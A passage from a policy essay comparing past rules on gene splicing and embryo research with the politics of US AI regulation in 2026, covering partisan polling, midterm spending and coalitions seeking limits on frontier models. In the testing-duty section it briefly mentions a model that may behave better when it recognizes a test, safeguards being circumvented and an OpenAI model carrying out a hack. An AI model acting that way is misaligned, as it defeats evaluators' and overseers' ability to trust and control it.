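The Guidelines bound any institution that took NIH money for this research. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval, NIH withdrew some of his funding. Private companies were exempt. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, including several that would have covered industry, but scientists lobbied against them and none reached the floor of either chamber. Fifty-one companies had voluntarily registered their safety committees with NIH by 1983.

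NIH soon loosened the rules. A workshop in June 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered containment levels and exempted classes of experiments, and it made further changes about every three months. Talbot, an NIH official with an interest in the rules' reputation, wrote in 1983 that a decade of work had revealed no actual hazard. Later experience has supported that judgment. But NIH did not adopt a formal plan for assessing the risks until September 1979, so the first loosening depended heavily on expert opinion.

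The Guidelines are now 50 years old, and NIH wants to replace them. The new policy would also cover unmodified microbes that cause human disease, stop covering genetically modified plants, and let a single committee member approve some low-risk work (NIH, 2026). Coverage would depend less on whether a scientist had spliced DNA and more on whether the material could hurt somebody, which is the change that critics of Europe's GM laws have wanted for decades.

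### The dispute in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, and a local weekly ran the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings, where he told the university's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning its abbreviations (transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). One residents' group wrote that an accident with spliced DNA could be worse than one with a nuclear weapon (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing 'God's Law'*). On July 7 the city council voted 5 to 4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months (Science for the People, *Current Opinion*), and it later extended the halt by three more.

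The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, appointed residents to it, including a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse, a physician and a former mayor who sold heating oil. The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for their laboratory plans. In a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a board of advocates and neutral citizens because the advocates would spend their time trying to sway the rest. He had rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and most of them had a settled view.

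The members heard roughly 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council defeated Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then adopted the board's recommendations without dissent. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci voted for them but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Wald and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist on the other side of the debate, both praised the board.

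Cambridge's rules gained defenders quickly. The biotechnology company Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1982, partly because the rules were clear. *From Controversy to Cure* quotes Vellucci as saying at the opening that he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes". The city's biosafety committee still issues permits, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Laboratory Biosafety*, and permit holders pay for its staff.

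The case partly supports both organizers who want a fight and advocates of consensus. Without the mayor's campaign, Harvard would have decided the matter itself. But the campaign alone produced only a temporary halt, which passed by one vote. The lasting rule came from people who had no stake in either side and enough time to learn the subject. Sullivan also asked them only whether P3 work might harm public health, not whether anyone should be splicing genes. A ban would have achieved little anyway, since scientists could move. Barbara Ackermann, the councilor who steered the rules through, predicted that they would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

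### What the scientists left out

Almost everyone with a vote at Asilomar was a scientist, and many wanted to do the experiments they were judging. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. NIH's advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists, and added two nonscientists in 1976. NIH did not require until 1978 that at least six of 25 members have expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or public health. By then the committee had settled the main design of the rules.

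The organizers also limited the agenda to accidents, setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had "completely ignored" deliberate misuse. *CRISPR Democracy* (Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, 2015) argues that Asilomar turned a broad question about how people should use genetic engineering into a technical one about containing it, which scientists were best placed to answer. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) defends the record and takes the first Guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

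The scientists were too strict about accidents, and a board of Cambridge residents reached nearly the same conclusion as they did. That is good evidence that the scientists did not write the rules to suit themselves. The criticism of the agenda is stronger. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared it irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until safety and public agreement were established. The statement did not stop the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who announced the birth of edited twins three years later. A Chinese court jailed him in 2019.

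Still, the narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, because a meeting of less than four days could not also have settled questions about germ warfare and the future of human heredity.

### How Britain chose 14 days

After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF) was born in 1978, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Its 1984 report proposed a licensing body and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Around then, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the beginning of the body's layout, and an embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock wanted a number that nobody could dispute. "Everyone can count up to 14," she said, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). Three of the 16 members rejected embryo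 research altogether.

The argument continued after the report. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, which anti-abortion groups supported. Only parliamentary delaying tactics stopped it. Researchers and families with genetic diseases founded a group called Progress to oppose such bans, and it campaigned on miscarriage, infertility and inherited disease. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, so laboratories were following Warnock's rules before any law required it. Days before the decisive vote in April 1990, doctors in London reported pregnancies from embryos they had screened for genetic disorders. The Commons then approved research up to 14 days by 364 votes to 193.

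Both sides campaigned hard, but the parties let their members vote according to conscience, so neither research nor opposition to it became a party's policy. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created a regulator, the HFEA, which licenses clinics and research projects and gets most of its income from clinics' fees. Growing an embryo past the 14-day limit is a crime. In 2008 a Labour government updated the act, again with free votes on the contested parts. The update allowed research with embryos that mix human and animal material, and applied the same limit to them.

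### The limit starts to bind

When Parliament adopted the limit, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory long enough to reach it. In 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The limit has been law for 36 years but has constrained research for only about ten of them.

The regulator itself now wants to extend the limit. According to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, the HFEA proposed in 2024 that researchers be able to apply, case by case, to work up to day 28. Parliament would have to amend the act, including its reference to the primitive streak, and the government has no bill to do so. On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent body that had spent more than a year on the question, recommended a maximum of 30 days,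 with the HFEA setting an enforceable limit for each project. Researchers could then study how organs begin to form and how the neural tube closes, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord.

Opponents remain. Right To Life UK accuses the HFEA of ignoring the responses to its own consultation. *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* describes people who accept the existing law but want more research within the 14 days before anyone extends the limit. Anna Smajdor, a professor of ethics at Oslo, raises a harder objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She argues that the limit had "little if any effect" on scientists when they accepted it, that they asked for an extension once it began to affect them, and that the promises of medical benefits come from the people who want to do the research.

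The hazard here is moral, so whether the 14-day rule fits it depends on the reader's view of embryos. Someone who believes that a person exists from conception would not allow even one day of research, while someone who thinks an embryo's moral claims grow as it develops would find a limit somewhere in the first weeks reasonable. Inspectors can check whether a laboratory has kept to the limit, which they could not do with a rule requiring "respect" for embryos.

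### The American contrast

In 1979, five years before Warnock, the American Ethics Advisory Board proposed the same limit, finding IVF research acceptable up to 14 days after fertilization. The board had to review any such research that was federally funded, but the government let it lapse in 1980 and appointed no successor, so for more than a decade no IVF project could get federal money. Congress removed the review requirement in 1993. In 1996 Republicans added the Dickey-Wicker amendment to a spending bill. It forbids the federal health department to pay for research that creates or destroys embryos, and Congress has renewed it every year since.

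The two committees gave similar advice, so it is hard to credit Warnock's report alone for Britain's law. Anti-abortion groups opposed embryo research in both countries. The British parties treated abortion as a matter of conscience, while the American parties were taking opposite sides on it during the same years.

Researchers using private money isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can grow into almost any tissue, but scientists normally destroy an embryo to obtain them. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to work on cell lines that already existed. Congress voted to lift that restriction in 2006, with 19 Republican senators in favor, but Bush vetoed the bill. President Obama reversed the policy by executive order in 2009. By January 2026 NIH had approved 503 lines, but it then stopped reviewing new ones while it considered whether other cells could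 replace embryonic ones (NIH, 2026). The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, applauded the review (Louttit, 2026, in *Public Comment*), and the main society of stem cell researchers objected. The pause has had little practical effect so far, because scientists may still use the approved lines and NIH had not approved a new one since December 2023.

None of these decisions restricts what a private laboratory may do. No federal law sets a 14-day limit, although scientists have generally observed one and some states ban embryo research. During the Bush years, universities used private money to set up separate laboratories for work that was forbidden on NIH equipment. The federal rules therefore serve both sides badly, because they slow research that supporters consider valuable but do not stop scientists with other funding from destroying embryos.

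Conflict did produce one durable rule, the ban on funding embryo research. It has lasted 30 years, under presidents of both parties, because it is attached to spending bills that few legislators will hold up over the issue. Stem cell policy, by contrast, depended on presidential orders and changed when they did.

### Were these easy cases?

In 1974, gene splicing had almost no industry and no customers. Most of the scientists depended on a few public funders, so a condition on grants could reach nearly all of them. Embryo research in Britain is smaller still, with a few dozen licensed projects at most. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, raise their own money and already have products that people use every day.

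Slow change explains well why the embryo limit lasted, since science took 26 years to catch up with it, but it doesn't explain why the Guidelines did. Gene splicing went from a laboratory curiosity in 1972 to an approved drug, human insulin, in 1982. The Guidelines kept up because NIH could revise them every few months, whereas the EU's GM laws, which began from similar fears, needed 25 years and a new regulation to adapt. This is the best evidence in these cases for writing flexibility into a rule. But flexibility is also a risk, because officials could have loosened a rule against a real danger just as easily.

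Culpepper warns about what experts can win when the public isn't paying attention, and that warning applies here because the regulated group helped write both sets of rules. But both processes drew public scrutiny. A hostile city council examined the Guidelines, and Parliament argued over embryo research for six years. The final rules were still close to the ones experts had drafted.

| Rule | Durability | Fit with the hazard | Party division |
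|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | In force after 50 years, much loosened; replacement proposed | Too strict on accidents at first, then corrected; silent on misuse | Little |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | In force after 49 years | Good on accidents | Council split over the halt, then unanimous |
| British 14-day limit, 1990 | Survived three changes of governing party | Easy to enforce; depends on one's view of embryos | Free votes, with both main parties split |
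| US embryo funding ban, 1996 | Renewed every year for 30 years | Poor, since private work is legal | Republican proposal that both parties renewed |
| US stem cell funding policy | Changed in 2001, 2009 and 2026 | Poor | Divided, though some Republicans crossed over in 2006 |

Consensus probably helped these rules last, but we can't tell from these cases how much, because the conditions were favorable and failures are harder to find. A historian could list every public call by scientists since 1970 to pause or limit their own research, including the forgotten ones, and record how many laboratories were involved, whether anybody was selling a product, and whether the limit stopped work that was already possible. If the limits that restrained somebody lasted about as long as those that didn't, agreement is what made them last. The minutes of NIH's advisory committee would show whether each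 loosening of the Guidelines followed new evidence or a request from a company.

The most direct test may come if Parliament raises the limit to 30 days and researchers learn to grow embryos for longer. Researchers would then have to stop work they could otherwise continue, and the HFEA would have to enforce the limit. An immediate campaign to raise it to 45 days would support Smajdor's argument.

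## Is AI regulation dividing the American parties?

AI has not yet divided Americans by party as sharply as embryo research did. In 2026 polls, Democrats and Republicans wanted mostly the same safeguards, though they disagreed more about how fast AI should develop. Their leaders are further apart, mainly because President Trump opposes both a slowdown and much state regulation.

### What voters want

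The parties are closest on specific safeguards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, in a sample of 1,007 likely voters, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports that in a February survey of 2,509 adults, 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favored a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, and 82% and 78%, respectively, favored a treaty on large-scale AI.

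Both polls probably overstate the agreement. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and people can endorse an off switch without giving anything up. The Maryland researchers picked policies that were already popular with both parties in earlier surveys, and they drew respondents from opt-in online panels.

Support for AI regulation stays high when a question mentions a tradeoff. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Republicans and Republican leaners are about 40% of adults, so even if the other 14% all came from that group, nearly two-thirds of the group would still be in favor. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 80% would let the federal government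 block a risky system.

The parties differ more on pace. In Labow's September poll, they were 22 points apart on whether AI was developing too quickly. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* around the start of June, found a gap of only five points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. With only two polls by different firms, it is unclear whether the difference comes from their methods or from Republicans becoming less worried over the summer, as Trump argued against slowing down.

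The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center has better evidence on change because it asked largely the same people the same questions twice. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers surveys of about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 people answered both. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

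The gap between the parties narrowed from 24 points to 22 on regulation and from 18 to 15 on data centers. With samples of this size, each gap could be off by about seven points, so the narrowing may be chance. But both parties moved in the same direction, and there is no sign that they moved apart.

The question about "too little" regulation measures more than views on AI, since a Democrat who gives that answer while Trump is president may be criticizing Trump. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a similar effect. By February, Democrats had more doubts than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern.

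### Which party voters trust on AI

In Labow's poll, neither party had a real lead on AI, and the largest group trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue.

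Poll results on which party would do better on AI depend on whether people can answer "neither". When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would do better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, and 84% of Republicans chose their own side. Voters without a firm view seem to fall back on their party when they have to choose. A general election also makes voters choose, so attitudes to AI could look more partisan in a campaign than in an ordinary poll.

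Democrats may have gained an edge since then. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a September survey of 1,074 likely voters, found that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue and that 64% of respondents wanted the government to regulate AI, while 26% preferred to leave it to the market.

### China or the companies

A Politico poll found broad fear of AI but less agreement about what to do. The London firm Public First, which has no connection to the Public First political network, surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico combined these groups and reported that 63% saw a real possibility. The total was 70%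 among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% among Trump's.

The timing probably raised those numbers. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on American AI companies to slow down together (Landymore 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

When asked whether to pause, 48% of respondents said that AI was already good enough and development should stop to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted to continue for the benefits. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by only 44% to 40%. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries, and Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

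People who see AI companies as the opponent want a law that restrains them, while people who see China as the opponent may worry that the same law would help China. Many people dislike both, and their answer to a survey question depends on which one it brings to mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight found that 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

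The wording of poll questions makes a large difference to the results. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters could choose careful development without accepting that America would lose its lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a firm that works mainly for Democrats. The survey asked directly about falling behind, and a majority still preferred stricter rules. In Politico's poll, the public was split. The safest reading is that fear of falling behind reduces support for regulation, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't turn most people against it.

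Support would fall unevenly across the parties. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important for the government to compete with countries like China. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans support a licensing rule, and opponents then argue that it would put China ahead. If that argument changes the minds of 5 in every 100 Democrats and 20 in every 100 Republicans, support falls to 75% and 55%. Majorities in both parties would still favor the rule, but the gap between them would grow from 5 points to 20 without anyone coming to like AI companies more.

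By contrast, Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll favored export controls, a restriction aimed at China, by 11 points more than Democrats did. This was the widest gap between the parties.

### What politicians have done

Politicians have divided mostly over who should regulate AI. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws makes them look more united than they were. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a shorter, five-year moratorium with its sponsor, Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the moratorium. Once it was clear that the amendment would pass, its opponents had nothing to gain by voting no, and only Thom Tillis did. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected to the moratorium, so the dispute divided Republicans in Washington from Republicans in the states.

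In December 2025, after congressional leaders failed to get preemption into the annual defense bill, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told his advisers to propose a federal law that would preempt many of those laws, with exceptions for some subjects such as child safety. His voters do not firmly support deregulation. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported in May that only 13% of them wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies.

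State legislatures have produced the main American laws on frontier AI. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Republicans held 22 of the Senate's 63 seats, so at least 17 of them voted for it. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. That law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It passed the California Senate 29 to 8 in September 2025. Ten of the 40 senators were Republicans, and most of those ten probably opposed it.

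Democrats have not been united either. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, which several of the state's Democratic members of Congress had also opposed.

In June 2026 three Republicans and three Democrats in the House, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft that combined federal safety rules with preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Violations could carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate their use. The frontier laws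 in California, New York and Illinois would become federal rules that state attorneys general could still enforce.

Safety groups were among the first to attack the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's bipartisanship and attention to loss of control but thought it did too little to justify overriding the states. The dispute was mostly among people who want regulation and cut across the parties, but it also made the compromise riskier for the Democrat who had joined it.

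In surveys for the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), majorities of Republican and Democratic voters in competitive states and districts blamed polarization on elected officials rather than the public. People would probably say this whether or not it was true, but the available votes and polls on AI partly support them. Trump's voters are less opposed to regulation than he is.

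### The midterms

Two networks of super PACs competed over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the network's nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats, so neither has tied itself to a party.

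By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total for Bores's race slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't mean that voters rejected AI regulation.

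The networks then mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In South Carolina's Senate race, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Republicans backed by the pro-regulation network did badly too, so the candidates' party probably explains the results better than their position on AI.

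Win rates can also mislead, because a group can raise its rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

Journalists and campaigners have nevertheless drawn conclusions about voters' motives. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), opposition to data centers helped shape key races. That is plausible, and Andrews evidently thought the nickname would hurt her opponent, but the Democratic wave makes it hard to confirm. A better test would compare the swing toward Democrats in precincts near proposed data centers with the swing in similar precincts elsewhere. The local ballot measures are stronger evidence because people voted directly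 on data centers, but the results reveal little about those voters' views on limits on frontier models.

Democratic control of Congress will change the agenda more than the number of votes needed to pass a law. Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027, and Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate committee that Cruz now chairs. Democrats can then hold hearings, demand documents from AI companies and keep a bare moratorium on state laws from reaching the floor. They could also try to deny the Justice Department money for suing states, although Trump would have to sign the spending bill. Because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto, any federal law on frontier AI before 2029 will still need Republican votes, and probably Trump's consent. Either party could decide that it would gain more from campaigning on the issue in 2028 than from compromising.

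### How far the sorting has gone

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants an off switch for the most powerful systems | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Favors a federal AI agency | Program for Public Consultation, February | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
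| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | The Express Tribune, September | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| Development should pause | The Express Tribune, September | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Opposes new data centers nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 |

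Voters have barely divided by party on the safeguards they want, and have divided moderately on pace, data centers and the government's record. Majorities of both parties still agree on most of these questions. That agreement may not last, since the parties were once about this close on global warming. Politicians have cast some cross-party votes, but their dispute over preemption is widening, and the president has taken a side.

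Further sorting by party would probably show up early in answers to the question of which party people trust on AI. If the share of partisans who prefer their own party on AI rose from about half to three-quarters, people would be treating AI as a party issue even if their views on regulation hadn't changed. Repeating the Annenberg questions would show whether those views were changing too. With samples of that size, a change of less than about ten points in the gap between the parties from one round to the next could be chance.

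Pollsters could also measure how strongly voters follow their leaders. In December 2025 the progressive group Demand Progress (2025) asked Democrats about a bill to block state AI laws, after telling them that it came mainly from "Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress". Such a question mixes opinions about the bill with opinions about Trump. A pollster could separate the two by describing the same bill to everyone and naming its sponsors to a random half. Detecting a 10-point increase in the gap between the parties would take about 3,100 partisans.

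If politicians were dividing by party over AI regulation, votes and campaign money would show it. A campaign-funding network might close its Democratic or Republican arm, or Republican legislators might turn against state laws like New York's, which at least 17 Republican state senators supported in 2025. If a frontier AI bill reaches the floor of either chamber of Congress in 2027, the number of members who vote against most of their own party will be the clearest measure yet.

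## Which coalition could win lasting limits on frontier AI?

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development*, 2026). Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Five overlapping kinds of coalition are campaigning for limits. They blame different people and want different rules, and only some of those rules would reduce the risks of frontier models.

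### What each coalition wants

Anti-corporate populists on the left and right blame the AI companies and their billionaire owners. In March 2026 Steve Bannon, labor unions, progressives and faith groups issued a declaration of 34 principles, including keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized the effort. Its president called the movement "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans" (quoted in Hardin, 2026). In September the institute put Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders on the program of the same Washington conference (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, *Hit the brakes*, 2026).

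The populists' most relevant demand came in May, when more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked him to test and approve the most powerful models before release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). But members of the coalition agree more on opposing AI companies than on what the rules should be. The safety groups' new allies don't necessarily share their most extreme fears (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A law that taxed AI companies heavily might satisfy many of these allies without making any model safer.

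Opponents of data centers have a more immediate grievance. Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, learned that a company would build a data center 300 yards from their home. They feared for the local water supply and began a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported the project, according to The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026). Olson's problem hardly arises here, because each household has a lot to lose. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025, by a count that Brookings cites. These campaigners want bans, pauses or a local vote, and they are up against developers and the officials who approve the buildings.

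Parents' groups blame chatbot companies and want protections for minors. Artists' groups blame companies that train models on their work, and want consent and payment. Unions want limits on replacing workers with AI. These single-issue groups can win quickly. In 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. But such laws rarely affect how companies build their most capable models. A strict copyright rule would make training those models more expensive, but a company that paid every author could still train a dangerous one.

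Security specialists worry that criminals or foreign governments will misuse or steal a powerful model, or that a model will attack computer systems on its own. They want government testing and export controls. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump set up voluntary security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing. It also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that month to obtain export licenses for two models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further and require the Energy Department to run a program that tests advanced models for dangers including loss of control (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

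Experts who work with cooperative companies usually name no opponent, and they have helped win the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, would add independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These rules address catastrophic risk directly, but a company can disclose a danger and still release the model.

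### A moratorium or a testing duty

Suppose a company plans to train its next model in a new data center, and the county bans such buildings. The company moves to another county and starts four months late. Suppose also that one in ten models of this kind has a dangerous ability its developer misses, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The delayed model still has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability its developer misses, unless researchers use the extra four months to find the problem.

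Suppose a law requires the company to give government testers the model for 30 days before release and lets them block its release. If the testers would detect the dangerous ability 60% of the time, the chance of releasing a model with that ability falls from 10% to 4%.

A wider moratorium would cause a longer delay but would still be a poor way to reduce this danger. In July 2026, New York's governor paused permits for the largest data centers for up to a year, mainly to protect the power grid and the environment. Companies had not been choosing New York for their biggest centers anyway, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Even a national freeze would leave existing buildings running, and companies could fill them with better chips. If computing per unit of electricity grew by 40% a year, the same buildings could do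 almost twice as much work after two years.

The testing duty has its own gaps. Before release, a model can do harm while the company trains it or uses it internally, and a thief can steal it. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better during the test than after it. A House bill introduced after an OpenAI model carried out a hack would partly close these gaps by letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Testing also needs skilled staff and officials willing to refuse a powerful company, whereas a building inspector can enforce a moratorium.

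### The coalitions on the four tests

| Coalition | Adopted | Lasted | Fit with frontier risks | Party division | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populists | No binding rule on frontier models | Nothing to test | Good if they win testing, poor if they settle for a tax | Leaders from left and right | Tobacco campaigns of the 1990s |
| Data center opponents | Many local bans, one state pause | Untested; New York's pause lasts a year at most | Poor | Small locally, growing among state politicians | Protests at nuclear sites |
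| Single-issue groups | Several laws on images and chatbots | Untested | Poor | Little on children | Tobacco Control Act of 2009 |
| Security specialists | Export controls and voluntary tests | A president can change both alone | Good on misuse and theft | Little in Congress, but the White House opposes mandates | TikTok law |
| Experts and companies | Laws in three states | Untested; Congress may override them | Partial, since companies must disclose but need not stop | Moderate | NIH Guidelines on gene splicing |

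Nuclear sites are the closest comparison. Local campaigns stopped particular reactors, as they are now stopping particular data centers. But the utility at Wyhl could not have supplied its customers from another continent, whereas an AI company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power. Voters in four Ohio cities banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while five other Ohio communities banned them outright, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed ten of the state's local measures and won them all. But the governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine, who have called for statewide pauses, are all Democrats, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes data centers as a prominent part of Democratic platforms in Texas. In New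 York, Governor Hochul's Republican opponent opposed a statewide pause. The issue could divide along party lines within a few years.

Single-issue laws resemble the 2009 tobacco law, which banned the candy flavors that appealed to children but left most cigarettes on sale. Protecting children was worth doing in its own right, and it was also the part of the problem that legislators found easiest to agree on.

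The expert-led laws matter more than their modest requirements suggest because they are the only binding American rules aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Their effect depends largely on how officials carry them out. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Regulators would give the law some force by checking whether companies follow their published plans. Merely filing the plans would confirm Culpepper's fears about rules that industry accepts.

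### Threats and violence

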